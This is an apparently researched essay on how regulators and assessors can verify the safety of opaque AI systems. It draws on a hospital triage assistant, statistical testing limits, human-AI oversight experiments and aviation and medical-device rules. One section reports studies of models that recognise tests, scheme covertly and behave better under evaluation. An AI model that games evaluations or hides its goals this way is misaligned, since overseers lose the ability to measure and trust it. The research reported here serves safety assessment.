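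Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives, can show how much testing a design inspection replaces. Suppose an assessor thinks that a tool either never makes a particular error or makes it once in 10,000 cases. If she considers the two equally likely at the start, she needs about 29,000 cases without the error before the probability of the worse alternative falls to 5%. If inspecting the design has already made her 90% confident that the error never occurs, she needs about 7,500.

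*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* develops a careful version of this method for driverless cars. The assessor states only a few beliefs that she can justify, then assumes the worst case consistent with them. The result is only as reliable as those beliefs, and she may have little basis for any of them if the system is an opaque network.

Reasoning about the parts has limits even for a simple tool. The check on oxygen readings does not help a heart attack patient whose readings are all normal. The hospital needs records to learn how often product (a) misses such patients, and the rule of three applies to this product too.

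Engineers can choose designs that allow more of this reasoning. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argued that mathematical proof is practical for aircraft computers only if engineers design the system with proof in mind and limit the number of interacting components. Doing this for one part of the system may be enough. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out that the subsystem that brings a driverless car to a safe stop can work without machine learning, so that engineers can verify it by conventional means.

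Bev Littlewood and John Rushby worked out the arithmetic for a complex program backed by a very simple one. As *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains, the structure of such a system leads to a formula that any engineer can use. The chance that both programs fail on the same case is at most the failure rate of the complex program multiplied by the probability that the simple one has any fault at all. If the network errs once in 10,000 cases and the assessor is 99% sure that the simple program is perfect, the combined figure is one in a million. The three voting programs needed independent failures, but this argument does not, because a perfect program never fails. (The assessor's doubts about the two programs must still be separate.)

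The hospital could apply this by putting the oxygen rule in front of product (b). But a simple rule protects patients only from dangers it can recognise, and the hospital wanted the assistant largely for cases that such a rule would miss.

### Three assumptions that rarely hold

The rule of three assumes that the test cases come from the same population as the cases the system will handle in use. Suppose 1% of next winter's patients describe their symptoms in ways that don't appear in the hospital's old records, and product (b) makes a dangerous error on one in ten of these patients. Its overall error rate will be at least one in 1,000, ten times the target, even if it made no errors on 30,000 old records. Testing it on more old records would not reveal the problem.

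Real data can also mislead when it lacks detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that either lets a driverless car carry on or intervenes. A log may record that the monitor failed without recording whether it braked unnecessarily or failed to brake for a pedestrian. Salako and Muhammad found that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

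They also describe the difficulty of deciding what counts as a failure. If the car brakes and nothing happens, that does not show that braking was unnecessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if it had not braked. In the hospital, a patient whom the assistant ranks as urgent is treated early and may recover for that reason, so the hospital would find it hard to say afterwards whether the rank was correct.

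Independence is doubtful too. Salako and Muhammad call it "only approximate, at best" for successive decisions by the same vehicle, and patients who arrive during one flu outbreak resemble each other. Testing is harder still when a system can recognise a test. Michael Cohen and colleagues have argued that tests of advanced agents with long-term plans may be either dangerous or uninformative.

The formula also holds only if the system stays the same. If the provider of product (b) updates its model every month, the hospital will never reach 30,000 cases on one version, because collecting them takes five months. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* notes that developers expect the learned parts of a car to improve during testing, so the statistics have to allow for a changing failure rate. Some newer methods described by Salako and Muhammad carry evidence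 over from the old version to the new one by assuming that the change was an improvement. That assumption may be reasonable for a small repair to conventional software, but after a large network is retrained, the assessor still needs to find out whether it improved.

### Can one program decide whether another is harmful?

Some researchers have argued the stronger claim that no amount of analysis could settle whether an AI system is safe. They rely on the theory of computation, particularly a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

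Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. According to the theorem, if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can examine every possible program and always determine correctly whether it has the property.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. Suppose someone had a perfect detector of harmful programs. For any harmless program T, one could write a new program that runs T and then does something harmful. The new program would cause harm only if T stops, so the detector would reveal whether T stops. Because T could be almost any program, the detector would do what Turing proved impossible.

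In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) applied this construction to advanced AI. They argued that a program designed to contain a superintelligent system would have to work out in advance whether running the system would harm people, and that no program can do that in general.

The theorem is correct, but it assumes a detector that handles every possible program, always gives an answer and is never wrong, and it lets the programs use unlimited time and memory. A regulator needs much less. It can use a checker that approves a program only when it finds a proof of safety, though this checker will also refuse some safe programs. Compilers, the tools that turn source code into runnable software, already work this way when they reject code that might mix up text and numbers, including some code that would have run without trouble.

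A theorem about all programs does not show that any particular program cannot be checked. The argument about oxygen readings was a complete proof about product (a), and it remains valid despite Rice's theorem. Engineers who want such proofs write programs that permit them, as Johnson and Butler recommended.

Rice's theorem does not cover a neural network of fixed size that reads an input of limited length. Such a network stops after a fixed number of steps, so a checker could in principle try every input, but this can take too long to be practical. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites the result that verifying properties of neural networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The paper puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, far below the size of a language model. The NP-completeness result also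 describes the worst case, and engineers have proved properties of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. An AI agent that runs in a loop, stores notes and writes its own code is closer to the unlimited programs that Rice's theorem covers.

So the theorems rule out a universal safety checker, which no safety law requires. They don't settle whether anyone can build a system that is both checkable and as useful as a large language model.

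### Are errors in language models unavoidable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) offers a proof that every language model must sometimes state falsehoods. Its theorem is that for any language model a computer can run, there is some task with computable answers on which the model gives infinitely many wrong answers, however long it trains.

The proof constructs the task from two numbered lists, one of the versions of the model that training produces, in order, and one of all possible questions. The correct answer to question 1 is defined as one that version 1 does not give, the correct answer to question 2 as one that neither version 1 nor version 2 gives, and so on. Each version is then wrong about every question from its own number onwards.

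The proof defines the correct answers so that the model must get some wrong, whereas the diseases of a hospital's patients do not depend on the software's output. The proof also does not show how often a model errs on an ordinary task. The same construction would work against product (a) or any other program that answers questions, so it cannot be a reason to treat complex systems more strictly than simple ones.

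A result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to practice because it ties the error rate to the training data. A language model gives each possible sentence a probability, so one can also use it to classify statements, treating the probable ones as true and the improbable ones as false. A model that rarely produced falsehoods would be good at this. The paper shows that the rate at which a model produces errors is at least about twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements, apart from some correction terms. Where the data gives no basis for telling true statements from false ones, the model has to make mistakes.

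Birthdays of obscure people are an example, because no pattern lets anyone work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

This bound holds for a model trained only to imitate the statistics of text, before the developer adjusts it further, but not for a system that may decline to answer. Kalai and his colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, say "I don't know" to everything else and never make anything up. Product (b) could similarly refer doubtful patients to a nurse. If it referred every patient, it would be perfectly safe but useless, so the hospital needs to know how many patients it must refer to keep dangerous errors to one in 10,000. That depends on how well the model can detect its own uncertainty, which the theorem does not establish.

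### Certifying a system that nobody can read

Levy and Perl think statistics can still certify opaque systems. They propose that a public authority first openly set an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which the system must work, because both are value judgements. The developer then measures whether the system's failure probability stays below that limit, using tools called RoMA and gRoMA that need no access to its inner workings.

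RoMA starts from one input that the network classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian. It makes many slightly altered copies, adding glare or noise, and records the network's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer for each copy. It then fits a bell curve to these figures and uses it to estimate the chance that the network would misclassify an altered copy. The second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

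Some evidence suggests the estimates are accurate. RoMA came within 1% of the true value on aviation networks of 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact calculation. It took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. For a language model given inputs with typing errors, RoMA estimated that 94.44% of answers would stay stable, and the true figure was 94.61%.

An error of 0.17 percentage points, though small for many purposes, amounts to 17 cases in 10,000, and the triage target allows only one. The bell curve lets the developer estimate very rare failures from a modest sample, but only by assuming that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data. Butler and Finelli had warned against that kind of extrapolation. When language models are given text with typing errors, the figures often do not follow a bell curve, and Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee then no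 longer holds.

Levy and Perl's worked example, an automatic braking system, borrows the aviation target of one in a billion. They say a developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they do not give the number. Their formula for the margin of error, Hoeffding's inequality, requires about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> photographs at 99% confidence, even if none shows any risk. Counting failures would take about 5 billion. For the triage target at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 150 million cases, while the rule of three requires 30,000. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and could make developers abandon models that are safe enough. They present the braking system as a proof of concept and have not certified a real one.

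The certificate also covers only part of safety. The method uses only photographs that the network already gets right, so it measures whether those answers stay correct when the images are disturbed and leaves out pedestrians the network misses to begin with. It does not apply to unfamiliar conditions, deliberate attacks or unfairness, and random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. The developer must repeat the method after every significant update, though this does not require access to the model's internals.

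The proposal does answer the claim that an opaque system cannot be measured. An assessor who cannot interpret a network can still bound its failure rate for a stated task and conditions when the target is around one in 10,000. Levy and Perl's best contribution may be their first stage, since a public threshold would give assessors a shared meaning for the Act's word "acceptable".

### Risks that arise from interaction

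All these calculations treat the system as a separate object with its own failure rate. Researchers who study complex systems, such as ecosystems, financial markets and power grids, object that much of the danger comes from interactions between the parts.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) apply this to AI in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. They explain that the many components of a complex system interact in ways that make the behavior of the whole hard to infer, even for someone who knows every part. Small faults can spread. For example, a power cut can take down the internet, and the loss of the internet can cause more power cuts. Outputs can also feed back into inputs, as when forecasts of house prices influence the prices on which later forecasts are based.

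A triage assistant could be part of such a loop. Nurses might notice that certain phrases move a patient up the queue and start using them. The provider might then train the next version on their notes. Neither the nurses' behavior nor the model would be faulty on its own, and a test on old records would not include the new habit.

Many products may also rely on the same general-purpose model, and Kolt and colleagues point out that their failures may then be connected. A failure rate doesn't show whether they are. If a hundred hospitals use the same assistant, an error rate of one in 10,000 could mean isolated mistakes spread over the year or a hundred emergency departments going wrong on the same night. Having one AI system check another is also a weaker defence when both are built on the same model, because they may fail together, as Knight and Leveson's 27 programs did.

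Kolt and colleagues criticise the AI Act for defining the "systemic risk" of general-purpose models in terms of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects. They think this definition largely ignores unpredictable, cascading harm. Article 9 uses similar words for high-risk systems, so the criticism also applies to the list of risks that a provider must write before selling a system.

The working paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) goes further, arguing that regulators cannot list the risks of AI in advance at all, because risk arises from interaction and changes as companies adapt to the rules. For example, a company may split up a high-risk product to stay under a threshold, and the harm then moves to where nobody is looking. Paz says better risk models would not help, because the problem lies in the nature of the system and not in a lack of knowledge.

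This is an argument by analogy, without a theorem or measurements behind it, and Paz overstates it. An incomplete list can still be useful. A hospital that lists mistyped readings, unusual phrasing and invented symptoms has dealt with real dangers, even if it has not thought of the nurses' new habit. The analogy is much stronger for some systems than for others. Kolt and colleagues themselves expect less severe risks from AI that works in a closed environment with few connections to other systems. That describes product (a) well, and it would describe product (b) better if the provider froze the model between assessments and did not train it on the hospital's notes.

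## What experiments show about making and checking safe systems

A measured failure rate is useful only if new patients resemble those in the old records and the system behaves in use as it did in the test. A hospital may also rely on nurses to catch some errors, perhaps by reading the software's explanation of its ranking. Researchers have tested all these expectations. The results are mostly discouraging for language models, but a very large Swedish breast-screening trial had encouraging results for a different kind of neural network.

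### Accuracy with unfamiliar patients

A model that does well on a medical exam may still struggle with a patient. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six language models on 1,273 cases based on the American medical licensing exam. Each model received the cases in three formats: a written case to answer once, a simulated patient to question over several turns, and a simulated patient with a cognitive bias (a systematic error of thought, such as clinging to a first guess) to question.

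Each model's accuracy in the ordinary conversations was within 6 percentage points of its accuracy on the written cases. With the biased patients, all six models were markedly less accurate. A developer who tested only with written cases or unbiased patients would have missed this problem.

Emergency departments see many patients who insist that their chest pain is heartburn. Product (b), the assistant built on a language model, receives their opinion as input, but product (a), the scoring model, does not. The effect on triage could be larger or smaller than in the study, which used simulated patients and required the models to name a diagnosis rather than a level of urgency. The study also had no human participants, so nurses might have done no better.

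A model's robustness depends on how its inputs or setting change. In Levy and Perl's test, typing errors changed few answers. However, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which summarises an international review of the science, reports that performance declines in unfamiliar languages and cultural contexts.

Developers have reduced some failures. According to the press release for the same review, which the Australian news agency AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, invented statements are less common than before and many safeguards are improving, but current risk management techniques are "fallible". A provider that knew about the weakness could also train its assistant on conversations with stubborn patients, but that would not help with a weakness nobody has found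 yet, which was Pouget's original worry.

### Whether a model's explanations can be trusted

Pouget doubted explanation tools because of a 2020 finding that two of them, LIME and SHAP, can be made to give false explanations. Both tools explain a decision by altering the input many times and recording how the output changes. Many altered inputs are unlike any real case, such as a ten-year-old with a mortgage, so a dishonest developer can build a program that detects them. The program applies a discriminatory rule to real people and a harmless rule to the altered inputs, and the tool then presents the harmless rule as the explanation.

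This finding concerns deliberate deception and does not show that the tools are misleading when nobody is trying to manipulate their results. A regulator who distrusts a developer could ask for the program itself.

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text offers another kind of explanation, which would be very useful to a nurse or an auditor if it reflected what actually determines the answer.

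One common test of whether a model's reasoning is faithful, described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), uses a misleading hint. Researchers first ask a multiple-choice question and note the model's answer. They then ask it again with a added hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", naming an option the model did not choose. They keep only the cases where the model switches to B and check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. If the reasoning gives other grounds and doesn't mention the professor, many researchers would call it unfaithful.

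The paper disputes that last inference, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint and that searching for particular words can mislead. Its experiments used three fairly small models, with 3 to 8 billion adjustable numbers each, so the results are better evidence about the test than about the most capable systems.

Researchers can avoid the problem of wording by altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same when the steps before it are wrong, those steps probably did not produce it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how one group cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. The group found that faithfulness depended on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model. Another study found that three models trained to reason at length (QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking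 and DeepSeek-R1) were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, though it tested only hints that invite a model to agree with the user.

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested four frontier models in a situation closer to the hospital's. Each model could look for evidence of a danger before it acted. Whether a model looked depended most on the severity of the possible harm and the cost of looking, and less on the probability of harm. The reasons the models gave did not reliably show which of these factors governed the decision.

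The models that checked most often were not necessarily the ones that stopped most often after finding a problem. An assessor who gives the triage assistant a note saying "chest pain" therefore learns how it responds to chest pain, but not whether it would have asked about it.

A nurse can check product (a)'s ranking by adding up the points. Product (b) can give a much more readable explanation, but the nurse cannot assume that the ranking depends on that explanation.

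### Whether people catch the errors

The AI Act also requires effective human oversight. If nurses reliably caught the assistant's mistakes, it would matter less that engineers cannot prevent them.

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each difference in performance as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

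People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose from a fixed list of options (g = −0.27), and triage is such a task.

How well people and AI did together depended heavily on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. In another experiment by the same researchers, with the same design, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

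This is a problem for the idea that human oversight can make up for an unreliable system. A hospital would buy product (b) because it ranks patients better than its nurses do, and this evidence suggests that those nurses would struggle to correct it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with a similar result, in which fifty physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

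Some researchers plant errors in AI advice to see what happens when it is wrong, which averages over many tasks do not show. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

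The physicians with sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and those with the flawed advice in 76.1%. If the second group did as well as the first in the three cases where its advice was sound, it was right in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. The wrong advice therefore made physicians miss the right diagnosis much more often, though they still reached it in most of those cases. Errors would be rarer outside the laboratory, and a nurse who has seen a thousand good rankings may be less alert to errors in the next one.

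Better design can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* repeated much of this experiment with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of the six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light based on three other language models' ratings of the advice's accuracy. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The other models did part of the overseeing, so the traffic light would not reveal a mistake that they all shared with ChatGPT.

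Feedback, meaning that participants learn the right answer after each case, may also help. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the papers collected by Vaccaro and her colleagues, who had found that explanations made no significant difference. Berger and colleagues separated the experiments by whether participants got feedback. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both, they tended to do better (g = 0.3), though the range of uncertainty included no effect.

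Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback, and none varied it within an experiment, so the pattern may have other causes. Feedback is also hard to provide in an emergency department, where a nurse may never hear what happened to a patient she sent back to the waiting room.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently in a test than with real patients, because test text often differs from text in ordinary use and the model can respond to the difference. This ability has emerged from training in language models, whereas a developer had to build it deliberately in the LIME and SHAP experiments.

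Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied scheming jointly with OpenAI in September 2025. A model schemes when it covertly pursues goals its developers do not want. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a new training method reduced scheming significantly but did not eliminate it, and the models' growing ability to recognise the tests complicated the results.

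The researchers then examined whether recognising a test affected the models' behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and decreased when they introduced the thought that this was a test. The training had also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models that noticed the test and behaved well while it lasted.

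*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell evaluations from real use. It asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

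These scores measure what a model can do when asked directly, not whether it considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may differ from a company's traffic. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) adds that six measures of the ability in open models barely agreed with one another, so no single score is an adequate measure of it.

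There is evidence that models can recognize tests without being prompted to. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic read a network's internal activity and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a programming benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. In May 2026, Apollo Research reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test recognition Apollo had observed.

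Vishwarupe and colleagues use invented numbers to show how this can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a regulator allows covert behaviour in at most 10% of runs, and a test finds it in 5%. If recognising the test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, and the system passes when it should have failed. Repeating the test does not help, because the model recognises it each time. The assessor needs to measure the rate under conditions that the model takes for ordinary use.

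The best evidence that AI systems behave differently when they recognise a test comes from scenarios that researchers designed to provoke deception. Nobody has shown that a triage assistant would rank patients more carefully in a test than in use, but its provider would have to rule this out before relying on old records. The provider of product (a) would not have to, because a weighted sum gives the same twelve readings the same score in any setting.

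### A neural network that passed a large trial

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is the strongest evidence that an opaque network can be validated. It tested ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes as a convolutional neural network, a type suited to images.

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's other group, the Transpara software first rated each scan's risk. One radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the software's findings as support.

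Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two groups. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, January 2026) gives the final results. The figures for cancers found at screening come from an earlier analysis, cited in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

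| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. They matter because software could appear to do well by finding many harmless cancers while missing dangerous ones, which would later show up as interval cancers.

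The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result passed because the top of that interval was just under the 20% limit, but it does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and that, in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, the rate of false alarms was 1.5% in both groups.

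MASAI found a benefit when it compared radiologists who had AI support with radiologists who did not, and Vaccaro and her colleagues also found a clear benefit in that comparison. The trial had no group in which the software read the scans by itself, so its result does not conflict with the finding that people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone.

The trial did not require the radiologists to understand the network or the researchers to list the ways it could fail. Any failure that led to enough missed cancers would have raised the number of interval cancers, whether or not anyone had foreseen it. Such a trial therefore answers part of Pouget's worry about unforeseen failures.

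The trial cannot measure consequences that are too rare to appear in it. Even if a certain kind of error never occurred among the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000, by the rule of three.

### What the triage assistant would need

The breast screening trial was possible because the software had one fixed task, the outcome was measurable, the researchers could name the version they tested, and they could compare it with two radiologists, a standard the health service already accepted. Product (b) has some of these features.

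Nurses already rank patients, so their performance can serve as the human comparison. A trial could assign some patients to nurses alone and others to nurses with the assistant. The trial would also give the Act's word "acceptable" a practical meaning, at least for a regulator willing to accept the nurses' current error rate.

The outcome is harder to measure than in screening, but a randomised trial can do it by comparing deaths and late diagnoses between the groups. The trial doesn't need to settle whether each urgent rank was correct. A live trial also gives the model few cues that it is being tested, because the patients are real.

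The study would need many patients. Suppose the nurses make one dangerous error per 10,000 patients, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate with the assistant. By the standard formula, each group needs about 235,000 patients. Twenty departments that each see 200 patients a day would reach the total for both groups in about four months. The researchers would need more patients if they could count only deaths, which have many other causes.

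The task is only partly fixed, because patients can tell the assistant anything, in any language, whereas mammograms vary much less. A trial would measure the assistant's average performance on whatever patients said during the trial, and a new illness or a different population could change the result.

Stability may be the hardest condition to meet. MASAI used Transpara version 1.7, and almost five years passed between the first woman's enrolment and the final results. There is now a version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the two on past scans and found that the new version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers detected by screening, compared with 87.1% for the old one. The figures for interval cancers were almost identical. These results are reassuring, but they come from old records rather than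 another trial.

A triage trial could finish sooner, because patients who need urgent care usually get worse within days. The provider would still have to leave the assistant unchanged during the trial and keep selling the version it had tested. If another company supplies the underlying language model, the provider would also need that company to keep the old version running.

Trials of language models in medicine are at an earlier stage. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies have used written cases, and its own trial of a voice assistant used simulated consultations. The lack of a suitable trial may therefore be the only reason product (b) cannot yet be shown to meet essential safety requirements. That would be a reason to run one before the assistant goes on general sale.

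### What experiments leave open

Even if many remedies fail in experiments, another may work, so repeated failure cannot prove that a requirement is unachievable. Explanations seemed to make no difference to human oversight until Berger and colleagues looked separately at people who received feedback. Repeated failure still justifies asking a provider for evidence before accepting that its new safeguard works.

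A successful test covers only the conditions in which it took place. The MASAI trial tested version 1.7 of one product in Swedish screening, with at least one radiologist reading every scan. A hospital that bought version 2.1 and let it clear the low-risk scans alone would be using an arrangement that the trial never tested.

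## How other safety regulators have treated software they could not verify

Regulators of factories, aircraft, medical devices and driverless cars have had to decide whether to allow software whose inner workings nobody could fully check. Most have allowed some of it, usually by limiting what the software may do and preparing for its failure.

### Factories and process plants

When the pressure in a chemical tank rises too high, a sensor measures it, a controller compares the reading with a limit and a valve shuts off the flow. Engineers call this chain a safety function. ISA SafeSec (2024) explains in slides for an industrial safety event that engineers analyse the plant's hazards and then give each function a safety integrity level (SIL), which sets how reliable it must be.

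The international standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A function that works continuously can have at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours at SIL 1, the lowest level, and at most one in 100 million hours at SIL 4. By the rule of three, a hundred copies running without a failure would support the SIL 1 figure after about four months, but the SIL 4 figure only after more than 300 years. Since testing alone cannot support the higher levels, the standard also specifies how engineers should develop and check the software at each level.

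In 2010, IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, advised against AI but did not ban it. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineering blog from the chip maker Analog Devices, AI is "not recommended" at any level above SIL 1, and the standard is neutral at SIL 1. Pouget and Zuhdi attribute this advice to the difficulty of verifying an AI system's functions and components in as much detail as those of conventional software. The objection therefore concerns what engineers can demonstrate, and it would apply even to a network with an excellent record.

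Standards bodies have since begun to work out when AI might be acceptable. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, discusses three arrangements:

- AI carries out part of the safety function itself.
- A conventional safety function guards equipment that AI controls.
- Engineers use AI to design or develop the safety function.

A conventional guard is the easiest to reconcile with the 2010 advice. A neural network could adjust a furnace to save fuel, while an ordinary temperature switch would shut the furnace down if it got too hot. Engineers would then have to verify the switch but not the network, provided the switch can detect every dangerous state.

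Putting AI inside the safety function is harder. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), a comment on the technical report, describes how to verify and validate machine-learning components in safety-critical applications as an open question. ISO and IEC are now writing TS 22440, a technical specification with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The two organisations use technical specifications as precursors to full standards when a lot of uncertainty remains. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* lists the same three arrangements in its scope.

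ISO/IEC registered the part on requirements as a project in May 2024. It reports that the comment period for a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, so the series was still incomplete sixteen years after the original advice.

### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is admitting machine learning in steps, starting with software that leaves people in charge. Its *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* covered only Level 1, software that assists a person. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* added Level 2, in which a person and a system work together.

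In November 2025 EASA proposed rules based on this guidance, partly to bring the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation. The rules cover the same two levels and apply to systems that learn from data (Aviación al Día, *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, 2025).

The proposal does not cover software with more autonomy. One likely reason is that EASA expects the new rules to maintain the current level of safety, so a learned component would have to meet the same safety targets as any other. If its failure could bring down an aircraft, the target would be similar to the one failure in a billion hours discussed earlier, which no practical amount of testing can confirm. Software that suggests a route to a pilot needs much less evidence because the pilot can reject a bad suggestion. The amount of evidence therefore depends on how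 critical the function is as well as on its autonomy, and EASA (2026) describes its approach as "risk-based".

This approach relies on people noticing errors. The experiments with physicians give some reason to doubt that they will, since wrong advice from a language model led many of the physicians to miss a diagnosis. Pilots may do better because they practise for equipment failures, but EASA would need evidence of that for each kind of tool.

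Pilots have asked for strict limits. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes ECA, the European pilots' association, as saying that black-box systems are "considered unsuitable for such applications". ECA adds that calling a system AI does not make a lower level of control or understanding necessary. Regulators who applied this view consistently would exclude most neural networks from such applications, regardless of test results.

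EASA's approach is not yet settled. It planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to each field of aviation. The third issue of its guidance was also still a proposal in September 2026, when EASA briefed Asian and Pacific aviation authorities on its approach.

### Medical devices

Even without AI standards, European assessors were able to approve the 240 AI devices mentioned earlier, largely because most of them were narrow in scope. The assessors could also weigh each device's benefits against its remaining risk, a test that a manufacturer can pass with clinical evidence even if nobody can explain the network's individual decisions.

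Pouget and Zuhdi did not expect this approach to work as well for devices built on large language models. They thought regulators would have to develop new rules, because the existing ones suit static and predictable products.

IEC 62304, the existing standard for medical device software, would still help because it requires a manufacturer to assess any software it takes from someone else. If the supplier's documentation is inadequate, the manufacturer must add its own controls, risk analysis and tests. The provider of product (b), the triage assistant, would have to do this for the language model inside it. The provider could test the model on triage, but would struggle to rule out odd behaviour caused by the model's training on unrelated text.

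In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has concentrated on how devices change after approval. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that manufacturers generally have to make a new submission when they significantly modify a device. This requirement suits a fixed algorithm better than a model that its developer keeps retraining.

The FDA therefore lets manufacturers agree changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out what such a plan should contain:

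1. the modifications that the manufacturer intends to make
2. the methods for developing, validating and introducing them
3. an assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan for changes to a device together with the device itself. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each. The agency issued guidance on these plans in December 2024 and again in August 2025. The draft covered only machine learning, but the final version covers AI-enabled device software in general (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*).

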